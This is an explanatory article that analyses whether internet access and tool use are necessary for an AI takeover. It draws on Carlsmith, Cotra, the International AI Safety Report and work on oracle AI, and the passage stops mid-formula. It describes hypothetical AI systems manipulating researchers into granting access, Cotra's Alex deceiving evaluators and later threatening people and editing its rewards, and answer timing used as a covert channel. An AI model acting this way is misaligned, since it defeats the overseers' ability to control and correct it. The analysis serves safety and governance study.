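# Are internet access and tool use necessary for an AI takeover, and how much do they matter?

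## What is a direct affordance, and in what sense could it be necessary?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems take power for themselves and leave humanity without it. AI systems are programs, and a program changes very little outside its own computer unless its output reaches a network, other software, or a person. Some people find it obvious that internet access and software tools are a precondition for takeover. Others think that a capable enough system could manage with very little access, or could obtain whatever else it needed.

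The same language model, with identical parameters, could be placed in three settings. In a locked room, it runs on a server without a network connection, and two researchers read its output on a terminal and type replies. In a chat window, it answers questions from the public but can't browse the web or run programs. On a networked computer, it receives images of the screen, moves the cursor, opens web pages, runs code and sends email from its own account.

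The same model has different affordances in a chat window and on a networked computer. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2024) defines affordances as the "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world" that a system has available. Only the networked computer supplies direct affordances, meaning ones that the system can use without a person carrying out the action. In the chat window, the model can affect the world only indirectly, when somebody acts on its text. Suppose the model writes a script that deletes old files. On the networked computer it can run the script itself, but in the chat window a user has to copy the script into a terminal and run it, which gives them a chance to read it first and decide against it.

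The line between direct and indirect affordances is blurry, because a language model only produces output for something else to process. When it "clicks" a button, a surrounding program reads the output and performs the click. Sharkey and colleagues list monitors "and the people looking at them" as interfaces alongside robotic actuators and code interpreters. The useful difference is whether the recipient can decline to act. A code interpreter executes whatever it receives, but a person, or a second AI system with its own instructions, can decline. If a system needs human approval before it spends money or runs code, the affordance is still direct, because the human only permits the action and the machine performs it.

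Indirect channels also differ greatly in how much they let a system do. Sharkey and colleagues list the number of people a system interacts with as one factor that determines its affordances. By that measure, a chat window with millions of users gives a system much more opportunity to act than a terminal with two readers, although neither includes any tools.

A permission is what the system's operators authorise it to do with an affordance. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a playbook on loss of control, give the example of a social media site. A system may have the access to read posts there but no permission to publish any, or it may have permission to publish but no way of reaching the site. How well a permission limits the system depends on how the operator enforces it. A system whose account has read-only rights cannot publish from that account, but if the only barrier is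 a sentence in its instructions, that barrier is only as reliable as the system's tendency to follow instructions.

That tendency is a propensity, which is what a system tends to do when it has the capability and the opportunity. A capability is what it can do given suitable affordances. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate the difference with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model. Its propensity was usually to refuse requests for harmful content, but it had the capability to produce such content and did so when users found a way around its refusals.

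Writers on AI use these terms differently. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, defines a capability as an action that a system can autonomously execute with the tools and resources it has. Disconnecting a model from the network makes it less capable by that definition, whereas in Sharkey and colleagues' terms it stays as capable but loses an opportunity. Some apparent disagreements about whether access "makes AI more dangerous" are probably just differences in terminology.

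### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

Sharkey and colleagues go further and split capability itself, and most of what follows leans on their distinction.

- **Absolute capabilities** are the behaviours that a system could exhibit "given any hypothetical set of available affordances". A trained model in cold storage, which nobody has loaded onto a machine, still has the absolute capability to act as a chatbot.
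- **Contextual capabilities** are the behaviours that it could exhibit right now, with the affordances it currently has. A model that would browse the web competently if it had a connection is not contextually capable of browsing without one.
- **Reachable capabilities** are the contextual ones plus whatever the system could do with further affordances that it could eventually make available to itself from where it stands.

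The example for reachable capabilities concerns GPT-4, and has aged, but it is a clear one. The model may be unable to add two six-digit numbers. If it can browse the web, it can find a calculator page and add them there, so the addition is reachable though not contextual. (By the wording of the definition the addition is an absolute capability too, since one hypothetical set of affordances contains a calculator. Absolute capability is what the model could do if somebody handed it everything, which is a good deal more than what it can do unaided.)

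The contextual set is therefore a subset of the reachable set, which is a subset of the absolute set. Extra affordances enlarge the two inner sets but don't change the absolute set. Training on a fixed body of text does roughly the reverse, since the absolute capabilities may grow a lot while the system can still only output predictions. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) applies a similar distinction from philosophy to machine learning, between generic and specific capabilities. "Jian can hit a home run" is a generic claim, which can be true even when Jian has no bat, while "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch" is a specific one.

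In the locked room, an engineer can list the model's contextual capabilities by inspecting the set-up, which lets it put text in front of two people. Its reachable capabilities can't be found by inspection and have to be forecast, because they depend on what the model could get from the two people, and so on its skill and their caution. Much of the argument about isolation is over that forecast, between people who agree about how the model is set up.

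Absolute capability and affordances are independent in principle, and Sharkey and colleagues draw them as separate axes. They add that the two may become correlated for highly capable systems, which are more attractive targets for theft and might be better at spreading beyond their intended location.

### Takeover and loss of control

Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, reserves "takeover" for AI systems actively seizing power and disempowering humanity by doing so. He sets aside two other ways in which humanity might lose out: a group of people could use AI to seize power over everyone else, or widespread deployment could make the world too complex for humans to understand and steer. (He also separates several senses of disempowerment, which matter for whether control of physical things is needed.)

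Loss of control is broader. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines a loss of control scenario as one in which general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI instead describes humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix and colleagues point out that this does not imply the loss is permanent.

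The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes passive from active loss of control. In passive scenarios, people hand important decisions to AI systems and stop meaningfully overseeing them, because the decisions are too fast or opaque to follow, because people trust the system, or because a competitor has already delegated the same decisions. In active scenarios, the systems undermine human control, for instance by obscuring what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. Takeover is the extreme form of active loss of control. In a milder case, a system could hide its activity from its operator without seizing power over anyone else.

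*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) also distinguishes scenarios by speed, contrasting a quick, overt takeover with AI-induced threats and vulnerabilities that accumulate until some trigger causes a loss of control. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), people hold control at different levels, can lose some of it to systems far below superintelligence, and can lose it at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one.

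Direct affordances are not necessary for loss of control in general, at least if passive loss of control is possible. For example, if officials fall into the habit of approving whatever a chatbot recommends, they have lost some control to a system with no direct affordances. On passive loss of control, the *International AI Safety Report* cites research on automation bias, which includes many cases of people complacently following automated recommendations. Whether takeover requires direct affordances is harder to settle, because the system has to seize power actively and may meet resistance.

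### Three claims about necessity

"Takeover requires access to the world" can mean at least three things.

- **(a)** Takeover requires some causal channel from the AI system to the world.
- **(b)** Takeover requires direct affordances that people granted in advance.
- **(c)** Takeover requires direct affordances at some point, however the system obtained them.

Claim (a) is close to trivial. A model that is stored but not running can't take over anything, and neither can a running model whose output never reaches a person or another system. Hardly anyone who worries about AI takeover denies this. The claim also gives almost no practical guidance, because nobody can use a system with no channel at all, so even the model in the locked room has a terminal.

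The dispute is over (b) and (c), which are easy to confuse. Claim (b) implies (c), and (c) implies (a), but the reverse implications don't hold, so an argument can refute (b) without refuting (c). Sharkey and colleagues give such an argument. They imagine a dangerous system whose only outlet is a single terminal for talking to researchers. If its absolute capabilities are high enough, they suggest, it might manipulate the developers and auditors into giving it more affordances, such as internet access. Its contextual capabilities are small, but its reachable ones may be dangerously large. This thought experiment assumes the persuasive skill that a sceptic would question. If it is right, though, (b) is false, because nobody had to grant the system direct affordances before it began manipulating people. Claim (c) is unaffected, because the system does end up with internet access and presumably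 uses it.

A counterexample to (c) requires a stranger story, in which people carry out every action until the AI system holds power, and the system never operates anything itself. Whether such a story is coherent depends partly on how we define a direct affordance. A follower who runs every script the model writes, without reading any of them, is hard to distinguish from a code interpreter. Counting that follower as a direct affordance would make (c) true by stipulation and nearly as trivial as (a). It seems better to treat human followers as an indirect channel in every case, and on that reading (c) is doubtful.

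"In advance" in (b) means before the system starts acting towards takeover, which may be after launch. A company that begins with a chat window and connects the model to customers' computers a year later, because customers are paying for it, has still granted direct affordances in advance. Evidence that developers will grant access freely therefore shows that the condition in (b) will probably be met, but it does not refute (b). Whether the condition will be met is arguably more important than whether (b) is true.

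Stix and colleagues' precondition for loss of control is that advanced systems "have acquired or could independently acquire sufficient access" to resources, affordances and permissions. This covers both possibilities and is much closer to (c) than to (b).

### Every path uses a channel, but perhaps no channel is on every path

There is a tempting slide from (a) to a conclusion about the internet. It goes: an AI system must act through some channel, the internet is the main channel, so without the internet it cannot act. The slip is in the order of the quantifiers, the logician's term for words like "every" and "some". Compare:

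- For every path to takeover, there is some channel that the path uses.
- There is some channel that every path to takeover uses.

Every visitor to a walled town comes in through a gate. It doesn't follow that the town has one gate through which every visitor comes, and guards who close the north gate will mostly see people walk round to the east. In the AI case the picture might look like this:

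- Network path: model → internet connection → outside world
- User path: model → chat reply → user → outside world
- Manager path: model → written recommendation → manager → outside world

Each line contains a channel, and no channel appears in all three. Cutting the internet connection removes only the network path. Removing a channel blocks takeover only if every feasible path uses it.

A little notation helps with (b) and (c). For each feasible path p, let C(p) be the set of channels along it. Let D be the set of all direct affordances, and let G be the part of D that people granted in advance. Then:

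- (a) holds if C(p) is never empty.
- (b) holds if every C(p) contains at least one member of G.
- (c) holds if every C(p) contains at least one member of D.

Claim (c) is about a class of channels, so it could be true even if no particular channel in the class is necessary. A system without internet access might act through code execution on a local network, and one without code execution might act through a browser, but a system with no direct affordances at all might still be unable to take over.

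The diagram is also too short to refute (c), because the paths may converge later. Perhaps nobody can hold power over a modern society for long without operating some of its computers directly. If so, the user path and the manager path would both eventually require a direct affordance, and (c) would be true even though neither path starts with one. A defender of (c) should argue for this kind of late bottleneck. In the locked room, the bottleneck comes early. If the isolation holds, every path starts at the terminal, so switching the terminal off blocks them all, but also makes the model useless.

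Finally, more paths to takeover become feasible as a system becomes more capable. For example, a system can act through its users only if it can get them to do consequential things. The *International AI Safety Report* says that the feasibility of undermining human control depends on the resources and tools a system can access and on the safeguards around it, and that better safeguards raise the minimum capabilities a system would need. Cutting network access might therefore block every path for one model and almost none for its successor. A claim that internet access is or isn't necessary for takeover is incomplete unless it specifies how capable the system is.

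### Necessary conditions and things that make matters worse

A factor can matter a great deal without being necessary. If, to use invented numbers, a system has a 4 per cent chance of taking over with network access and a 1 per cent chance without it, then network access isn't necessary, but removing it eliminates three quarters of the risk. It is also possible for a necessary factor to matter very little. Electricity is necessary for an AI takeover, but knowing this is of almost no use to a regulator, because every system that anyone runs has electricity.

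Most governance work treats affordances in the first way, as something that raises risk. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's Code of Practice requires providers to consider a model's propensities and affordances as sources of risk, as well as its capabilities. Stix and colleagues likewise describe access as an external factor that can raise the overall risk. They think it reasonable to infer that limiting affordances and permissions would reduce that risk, but they do not estimate by how much.

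Other work does not assess access. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) grade the evidence for eight properties, including strategic deception, persuasion and autonomous replication. All eight are capabilities or propensities, so their overall verdict that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible" leaves open how much the risk would change if the same systems had fewer tools.

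Affordances can also change how bad an outcome is without much changing how likely it is. For example, two copies of a model might have the same flaw, with one drafting replies for a furniture shop and the other balancing load on an electricity grid. The flaw may surface equally often in both, but in the shop it costs somebody a refund, while on the grid it could cut power to a city.

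## Where does access to the world appear in arguments for AI takeover?

Any argument for AI takeover has to explain how a capable program on a server could lead to people losing power, which requires the program to affect something outside itself. Some writers list access to the world as a separate condition, some include it in a premise about capability or deployment, and others describe a world in which the system already has it. A reader who thinks companies could keep powerful systems offline can reject an explicit premise about access, but may accept a premise about capability without noticing that it assumes access.

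### Access inside other premises

An influential version of the argument comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He asks whether misaligned AI systems, roughly those whose objectives conflict with what people intended, will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. His argument has six premises, each conditional on the earlier ones:

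1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that have advanced capabilities, make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from having power over people.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways, on any input they would meet in deployment, than to build systems that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
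4. Some deployed systems will meet inputs on which they seek power in unintended ways and with high impact, causing (say) more than a trillion dollars of damage between them.
5. Some of this power-seeking will add up to the permanent disempowerment of more or less all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

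None of the six mentions the internet, software tools or any other form of access to the world. The definition of advanced capability and the word "deploy" imply such access.

A system has advanced capability, for Carlsmith, if it outperforms the best humans on some tasks which "when performed at advanced levels grant significant power in today's world". His examples are scientific research, engineering, persuasion or manipulation, and strategy in business, war and politics. But most of these tasks grant power only to somebody who is in a position to use the results. An engineer needs someone to build the design, and a strategist needs an army or a company. Suppose a model in the locked room beats every living general at written war games. It has the absolute capability for military strategy, in Sharkey and colleagues' sense, and almost no contextual capability, since the only people it can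 advise are two researchers at a terminal. Carlsmith's definition fits either reading. If he means absolute capability, premise 1 could be true of a completely isolated system and access has to come in later. If he means contextual capability, premise 1 already includes access. (Persuasion is a partial exception, because a persuader only needs a listener.)

Premises 2 to 4 concern systems that people deploy. Deployment presumably connects a system to customers, staff or machines, and without any such connection it couldn't cause the trillion dollars of damage that premise 4 requires. But a deployed system may have no more access than a public chat window provides. Anyone estimating the likelihood of premise 4 must therefore guess how much access deployed systems will have, and two people could reach the same estimate while assuming very different levels of access.

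Carlsmith discusses withholding access as a way to make systems safe. Developers can try to control a system's objectives, its capabilities or its circumstances, including the options open to it. For example, running a system on a computer without an internet connection might rule out certain kinds of hacking, and a factory robot may have no way of reaching the outside world. He compares this to hiring a contractor, Bob, who wants money for himself. Bob's selfishness does little harm as long as his employer pays him for the work and keeps him out of the company bank account. But if Bob were a better hacker, he might have access to the account without his employer knowing. Controls on a system's options therefore have to improve as the system becomes more capable.

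Someone who thinks isolation would work would dispute premise 3 of Carlsmith's argument. If developers could easily and reliably restrict what a system can do, they could prevent it from seeking power in practice even if its objectives were bad, and building a safe system would be easier than Carlsmith supposes.

In 2024 he published a framework for the narrower question of when it would be rational for an AI system to attempt a takeover, given its goals. He sorts the prerequisites into three groups.

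- **Agential prerequisites.** The system can make and execute plans, its planning actually drives its behaviour in the case at hand, it stays coherent for long enough to finish what it started, and its search for plans includes plans for takeover.
- **Goal-content prerequisites.** The system cares about some outcomes in the world, and over a long enough period for a takeover to succeed and then pay off.
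- **Incentives that favour takeover.** Taking everything together, an attempt looks better to the system than its alternatives. This depends on how well it could do without a takeover, on any reluctance to do what a takeover would involve, on which routes are open, and on how likely they are to work.

The model in the locked room could satisfy the first two groups completely. The means of takeover belong to the third, and a simplified calculation shows what access does there. Let p be the probability that an attempt succeeds, and let V_T, V_F and V_B be the value to the system of a successful takeover, a failed one and its best peaceful alternative. Leaving out any reluctance, an attempt is rational if

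p·V_T + (1 − p)·V_F > V_B.

Access raises p, the chance that a takeover succeeds, because it opens routes and makes existing ones more reliable. It can also raise V_B, the value of the peaceful alternative, since a system with customers and a budget may lawfully achieve much of what it wants, while a system confined to a terminal has little to lose. If a successful takeover is worth 100 to the system (V_T), a failed one 0 (V_F) and the peaceful alternative 20, a takeover attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 20 per cent. If wider access doubles V_B to 40, that threshold rises to 40 per cent. More access can therefore make a takeover both easier and less tempting. For a system whose goals conflict sharply with ours, the increase in p probably matters more, because peaceful cooperation offers it so little.

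Carlsmith used the framework to point out that the classic arguments rely heavily on systems so capable that they could take over very easily and by many different methods. Under that assumption, a system's starting affordances hardly matter, because blocking one path leaves many others and p stays close to 1. For less capable systems, he doesn't think there is a clean argument for expecting dangerous power-seeking, only a list of challenges that become more worrying as takeover gets easier. Access matters most for these intermediate systems, since it may determine whether an attempt is worth making.

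### Access as a change of setting

*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (Cotra, 2022) gives the clearest description of a system gaining access, in the form of a story. A company called Magma trains a model called Alex on a wide variety of difficult tasks, rewarding it based on human feedback and other measures of performance. Alex becomes a creative planner that understands how its own training works. Magma then puts many copies of it to work on science and technology.

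While Alex is in the lab, it has no direct access to the internet. It runs on Magma's servers, and Cotra assumes that the engineers can easily shut it down or go back to an earlier version. Alex earns reward by winning games, proving theorems and being helpful. It also earns reward by telling its evaluators what they want to hear, and sometimes by misleading them about how well it has done. Honesty is therefore not quite the best strategy even in the lab, but doing good work and appearing safe is an effective way to get reward.

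After deployment, many copies of Alex act on the world through the internet. They change technology so fast that people no longer understand their work in detail, though people still reward results that look good. Alex can now earn reward by delivering real discoveries and profits, but it can also alter records, threaten people, or edit its rewards directly and prevent anyone from changing them back.

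Cotra argues that Alex's motives don't need to change between the lab and deployment for its behaviour to change. Suppose Alex wants as much reward as possible. In the lab, an attempt to seize control would almost certainly fail, and the engineers would notice and correct it, so Alex's best strategy is to please them. After deployment, an attempt might succeed, which would let Alex keep its rewards high indefinitely. In terms of the inequality above, V_T can stay the same while p rises from almost zero to something substantial. The argument also works if Alex wants something other than reward, because control would give it the security and resources to pursue that instead. A long record of good behaviour in the lab is therefore poor evidence about behaviour after deployment, since Alex would behave well in the lab whether or not it would try to seize control later.

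Cotra states three assumptions, and argues that takeover is more likely than not if all three hold:

- **Racing forward.** AI companies keep trying to train the most powerful models they can, without stopping before the models could defeat humanity if they were so inclined.
- **Human feedback on diverse tasks scales far.** This kind of training, with larger models and harder tasks, eventually produces models that can advance science and technology on their own.
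- **Naive safety effort.** Companies work hard on everyday safety, but take only the most basic and obvious precautions against a takeover.

Access to the world comes up among the simplifications Cotra makes so that the story is easier to tell, not among her three assumptions. She supposes a fairly clean division between the lab and deployment, and doubts that a more realistic version would reach a different conclusion unless it changed one of the three assumptions. She expects the real division to be blurrier, with companies training and deploying models continuously over many years and the models learning from work in the world.

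The three assumptions make access much more likely, however. A company that kept Alex offline permanently, or had experts check each of its proposals before anyone acted on it, would be taking more than basic precautions and would lose much of the benefit it was racing for. Anyone who thinks companies will be more careful about access is therefore rejecting the first or third assumption. Cotra adopts both to work out what would happen without special precautions, and doesn't defend either as true.

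The story also can't show how much of the danger comes from internet access, because deployment also brings many copies of Alex, much faster technological change, and people who understand less and less of what is going on. A thousand offline copies whose designs Magma's staff build without understanding them might well be more dangerous than a single copy that browses the web while engineers read its logs.

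### Access as a condition of its own

The *International AI Safety Report* first treated access as part of the background, but now lists it among the conditions for loss of control. The first edition, published in January 2025, named two key requirements for commonly discussed loss of control scenarios: "markedly increased AI capabilities" and "the use of those capabilities in ways that undermine control". In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list three factors. The first two, "sufficient capabilities" and "harmful propensity", match the earlier pair fairly closely. The third is an "enabling deployment environment", which means that people must deploy the systems in settings where the systems "have or can gain the access and opportunity to cause harm".

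The first edition hadn't ignored the environment, since it let the minimum capabilities for loss of control vary with it. One way to put this is to write c for a system's capability, e for its environment, and c*(e) for the least capability that would be enough in that environment. The requirement for capability is then

c ≥ c*(e).

Giving a system more tools lowers c*(e), so the same system may be below the threshold in a chat window but above it on a networked computer. The first edition included the environment in the threshold, and the second lists it separately as a third factor. Both versions could describe the same dangerous combinations of c and e. The recent developments that Bengio and colleagues report under loss of control concern capabilities, so the third factor looks more like a clearer way of presenting the problem than a response to new findings about access. The change is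 still useful, because a regulator who sees the environment listed as a requirement may ask what companies connect their models to, as well as wanting to test the models.

Bengio and colleagues define a deployment environment as a system's use case together with the technical and institutional context in which it operates. They pick out three features:

- **Criticality** is the importance of the systems or processes that the AI system interacts with. Energy grids, financial systems and cloud computing platforms are critical.
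- **Access** covers the resources and channels through which the AI system can affect the world. Their examples are internet connectivity, cloud computing, external tools, and personalised conversations on social media or through a chatbot.
- **Permissions** are authorisations to take particular actions, such as running code, making payments, opening accounts or communicating with other systems.

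A system can have one of these features without the other. A model that summarises maintenance reports for the operators of a power grid works in a critical environment but has little access, while a shopping assistant may browse the whole web without touching anything critical.

Bengio and colleagues give the environment two different roles. They first treat it as necessary for loss of control, then write that its features influence how severe the outcome could be. An AI system with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks, and those opportunities might make loss of control possible. How critical the environment is seems to matter more for severity, because control of a power grid makes a failure worse whether or not it makes one more likely.

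The three features resemble the factors in an earlier playbook by Stix and colleagues for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation: deployment context, affordances and permissions. Stix is also in the writing group of the 2026 Safety Report, so the agreement between the two documents doesn't count as independent support.

A deployment context combines an environment with a use case. An army might use one AI system to transliterate old documents in its archive and another to select targets. Both systems are in a military environment, but only the targeting system is in what Stix and colleagues call a high-stakes context. That is a context where a malfunction would have severe effects and could spread too quickly for people to respond, for instance because the surrounding systems are complex. They name critical infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development. The evidence for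 this list is thin. The case for including infrastructure and the military starts from two concrete scenarios for each in the literature they reviewed, and the case for AI research rests mainly on growing attention and concern from companies and researchers. Still, few people would object to the list, or to their recommendation that nobody give an AI system direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

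Stix and colleagues propose that decision-makers first ask whether the task requires a given affordance, then consider every action it would make possible and the harm that could follow. Next, they should set permissions by the principle of least privilege, a standard rule in computer security that means granting only what the task requires. Suppose a furniture shop wants a model to answer customers' email. The model needs to send messages, but it doesn't need to create new accounts on the shop's cloud service, which might let it give itself more computing resources. The shop could then restrict the model to replying to people who have already written in.

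Stix and colleagues agree that a framework based on capabilities and propensities would be "intuitive and ideal". Their complaint is that nobody can apply one yet, for several reasons:

- Researchers disagree about which capabilities and propensities would be needed for loss of control. The first Safety Report included persuasion and offensive cyber skills in its list, for example, while the EU's Code of Practice included resistance to having one's goals changed.
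- They also disagree about what each capability consists of. Some think that a system would have to copy itself for autonomous replication to become a danger, and others don't.
- Nobody knows how much of a capability is too much. Anthropic defined one of its thresholds for AI research by whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and Google DeepMind defined one by how much a model had sped up AI progress. Neither company framed its threshold in terms of loss of control.
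- Several moderate capabilities might be dangerous in combination, and separate thresholds would usually miss this.

An operator who wants to reduce a system's access faces none of these problems, at least not immediately. The operator can look up what the system is connected to and remove some of those connections the same day.

This is a good reason to start with access, but it doesn't show that access contributes more to the risk than capability does. Applying the framework also requires assessing capability, because the list of actions that an internet connection makes possible is much shorter for a weak model than for a strong one. Stix and colleagues themselves advise allowing for the possibility that future systems will manipulate people into granting them more affordances and permissions. They expect the framework to work now and in the near future, but to become less reliable as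 systems get better at persuading people or getting around restrictions, until society may reach what they call a "state of vulnerability".

### Access as one variable among several

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give access a symbol. They write the potential of an autonomous AI system to produce consequential effects as

Π_auto = g(C, A, X, P, S).

C is capability and X is external access. A is autonomy, how far the system can choose and carry out actions with little human involvement. P is persistence, how long and how continuously it can act. S is strategic competence, the ability to anticipate and adjust to others' responses. The description of risk from misaligned systems adds two variables, M_a for how far the system's behaviour departs from what people intended and W for the weakness of the safeguards.

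Sienicki and Sienicki leave g unspecified and measure none of the variables. The equation only lists things that the outcome may depend on, and they warn against reading more into it. A catastrophe need not involve all five variables. A harmful user can supply the plan and carry it out, so the system needs little autonomy, and a single action could matter without any persistence.

For similar reasons, they reject a simple product. If someone wrote

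Π_auto = C × A × X × P × S,

then a zero for any variable would make the whole expression zero. A system that acted once and stopped would come out as harmless, however much damage it had done. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that a product might be right for some particular pathway, but whoever proposes it has to argue for it.

Whether the product is wrong about access depends on what X measures. If X counts only tools and network connections, a zero for a chatbot wrongly implies that it can't have consequential effects, since people may act on what it writes. If X counts every channel, including people, it is zero only for a system whose output reaches nobody and nothing, so multiplying by X is harmless. Sienicki and Sienicki use the broad meaning when they write that an AI system needs "some channel of influence" to have external effects. On their account, a system without any channel should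 therefore score zero, even though one without persistence should not.

They also offer an S-shaped (logistic) function as an illustration of how such factors might interact. A small version, with invented numbers, uses only capability and access, each set to 0 for low or 1 for high:

score = σ(−6 + C + X + 3CX), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

High access raises the score from about 0.002 to 0.007 for the weak system and from about 0.007 to 0.27 for the capable one. The last term produces most of the difference, because it contributes only when capability and access are both high. Somebody who studied only weak models would conclude that access hardly matters, and somebody who studied only isolated models would conclude the same about capability. These scores are not probabilities, and real systems may not behave like this. The logistic function also never reaches zero. If an outcome is impossible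 under certain conditions, such as the absence of any channel, a modeller has to add that separately, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out.

They also give reduced functions for human misuse, organisational failure and competitive pressure. All three functions leave out autonomy, persistence and strategic competence but keep capability, access and the weakness of safeguards. This fits the idea that access matters for AI risks in general, not just for takeover. However, the functions only reflect a judgement about which factors to include, and provide no evidence about how strong any of the effects are.

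### How the authors would answer claims (a), (b) and (c)

None of these authors discusses the three claims from the previous section in those words, so the answers below are inferences from their definitions and examples. Claim (a) is that a takeover requires some causal channel, (b) that it requires direct affordances that people granted in advance, and (c) that it requires direct affordances at some point, however the system got them.

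| | (a) Some channel | (b) Granted in advance | (c) Direct at some point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Yes, implicitly | Probably not | Leaves it open |
| Cotra | Yes, implicitly | True in her story | True in her story |
| Bengio and colleagues | Yes | No | Not by their definition of access |
| Stix and colleagues | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | Yes, explicitly | No | Probably not |

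Everyone cited here accepts (a), but none of their arguments requires (b). Bengio and colleagues ask for contexts in which systems "have or can gain" access, and "can gain" would be redundant if people had to grant all access beforehand. Stix and colleagues also allow for systems that acquire affordances on their own. Carlsmith's contractor might get into the bank account despite his employer's precautions, and an AI system that is good at persuasion might get access by asking for it. Cotra's story does satisfy (b), because Magma connects Alex to the internet before Alex tries to seize control, but one such story can't show that (b) is necessary, and she doesn't claim that it is.

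Their answers to (c) depend heavily on what they count as access. The precondition that Stix and colleagues set for loss of control supports (c) less than it appears to, because they define affordances so broadly that opportunities to influence people seem to qualify. Bengio and colleagues more explicitly include conversations through a chatbot, so a system that only talked to people could have access in their sense while lacking any direct affordance. Their third factor is compatible with (c) but doesn't imply it.

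Sienicki and Sienicki come closest to denying (c), because they hold that a system without direct tool access can still cause harm through people who act on its output. But causing harm is much easier than taking over. A chatbot that gives a hospital bad advice can hurt patients without gaining any power. Refuting (c) would require describing a system that gains and keeps power while people do all the acting. Carlsmith counts persuasion among the tasks that grant power, so such a system is conceivable, but his argument doesn't depend on one. He can leave (c) undecided because he expects people to deploy these systems anyway.

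## How far does a narrow output channel constrain an AI?

An AI system with no direct affordances can still influence people through its answers, so its operators might try to restrict those answers. In the locked room, they could replace the free text on the terminal with a list of permitted replies, or with a light that shows only yes or no. How much safer this makes them depends on how narrow the channel is and what people do with the replies.

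### The idea of an oracle

An oracle is an AI system designed only to answer questions. *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of a talk that year by the philosopher David Chalmers, says he suggested first creating advanced AI inside simulated worlds. Researchers would watch how the systems behaved and decide later whether to give them any access to the real world. Chalmers called the ideal version, in which nothing inside the simulation can get out, a "leakproof singularity".

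Chalmers soon conceded that a truly leakproof arrangement is impossible, or at least pointless, because people have to observe a system to learn anything from it, and what they observe affects them. He also thought information must not leak in, because a system that understood human psychology could work out how to persuade its keepers to release it. Today's language models don't meet that condition, because they are trained on human writing. Chalmers still expected simulated worlds to be useful in the early stages of advanced AI, when systems would be less able to escape.

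An oracle is an AI confined except for one deliberate output channel, its answers to questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed ways of controlling such a system in *Thinking inside the box* and found considerable challenges even in this narrow approach. Armstrong (2013) called oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs, but not particularly safe, because people can fall for manipulation or become dependent on the answers. The comparison is convincing if everything else stays the same, since taking away a system's other channels can only remove paths to takeover. But people might trust an oracle with more serious questions because they think it is harmless.

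Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes oracles, which answer questions, from three other kinds of system. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, a sovereign has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad goals, and a tool is software that isn't designed to pursue goals. If a furniture shop wanted help with its stock, an oracle would say which chairs to buy, a genie would order them when told to, and a sovereign would run the stockroom. A tool might be a program that plots last year's sales. An oracle differs from a genie or a sovereign in what it is able and allowed to do. Unlike a tool, it may have goals of its own, and most of the worry about oracles comes from that.

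### Measuring the channel in bits

The number of answers an oracle can choose from limits how much information each answer can carry. A bit is the information needed to tell two equally likely possibilities apart. If an oracle picks one of k permitted answers, the answer carries at most log₂(k) bits, and n such answers carry at most n × log₂(k) bits. A yes-or-no answer therefore carries at most 1 bit, and a choice from 1,024 answers carries at most 10.

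Suppose the operators in the locked room ask 20 yes-or-no questions a day for a year. The answers carry at most 20 × 365 = 7,300 bits, or about 900 bytes. That is enough for about 1,100 characters of free text, or a little under 200 words, if each character can be any of the 95 on a standard keyboard.

| Output | Most information it can carry |
|---|---|
| One yes or no | 1 bit |
| One choice from 1,024 answers | 10 bits |
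| 20 yes-or-no answers a day for a year | 7,300 bits |
| One 300-word reply in free text | about 11,800 bits |
| A one-megabyte program that somebody runs | 8 million bits |

A single chat reply can carry more information than a year of yes-or-no answers, and the program would take almost 1,100 years to send at 20 bits a day. A channel this slow rules out some actions completely. A model with a billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need about a million years to send a copy of itself through the yes-or-no light.

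The limit holds only if the operators count every difference that people outside can notice. If the oracle can also decline to answer, it has three possible outputs and can send up to 11,570 bits a year. If it can choose the second within a minute at which a yes or no appears, each answer may carry almost 7 bits instead of 1. The operators could prevent that by showing every answer at a fixed time. People often learn less than the maximum, because an answer they already expected gives them little information. If an oracle says yes 99 times out of 100, each answer carries only about 0.08 bits on average.

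### Why bits don't measure harm

Suppose officers at an early-warning station ask an oracle whether a radar signal is a missile attack. The answer is one bit, but a false yes could start a war. Now suppose a railway company asks the oracle for a proof that its signalling software can never send two trains onto the same stretch of track. The proof might run to a million bits, but a small, well-tested program can check every step. If the proof is wrong, the checker rejects it and the company is no worse off.

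What matters is who acts on an answer, whether they can check it first, and what they would have done without it. A rough formula for the expected harm from a false answer is

harm = d × (1 − v) × L,

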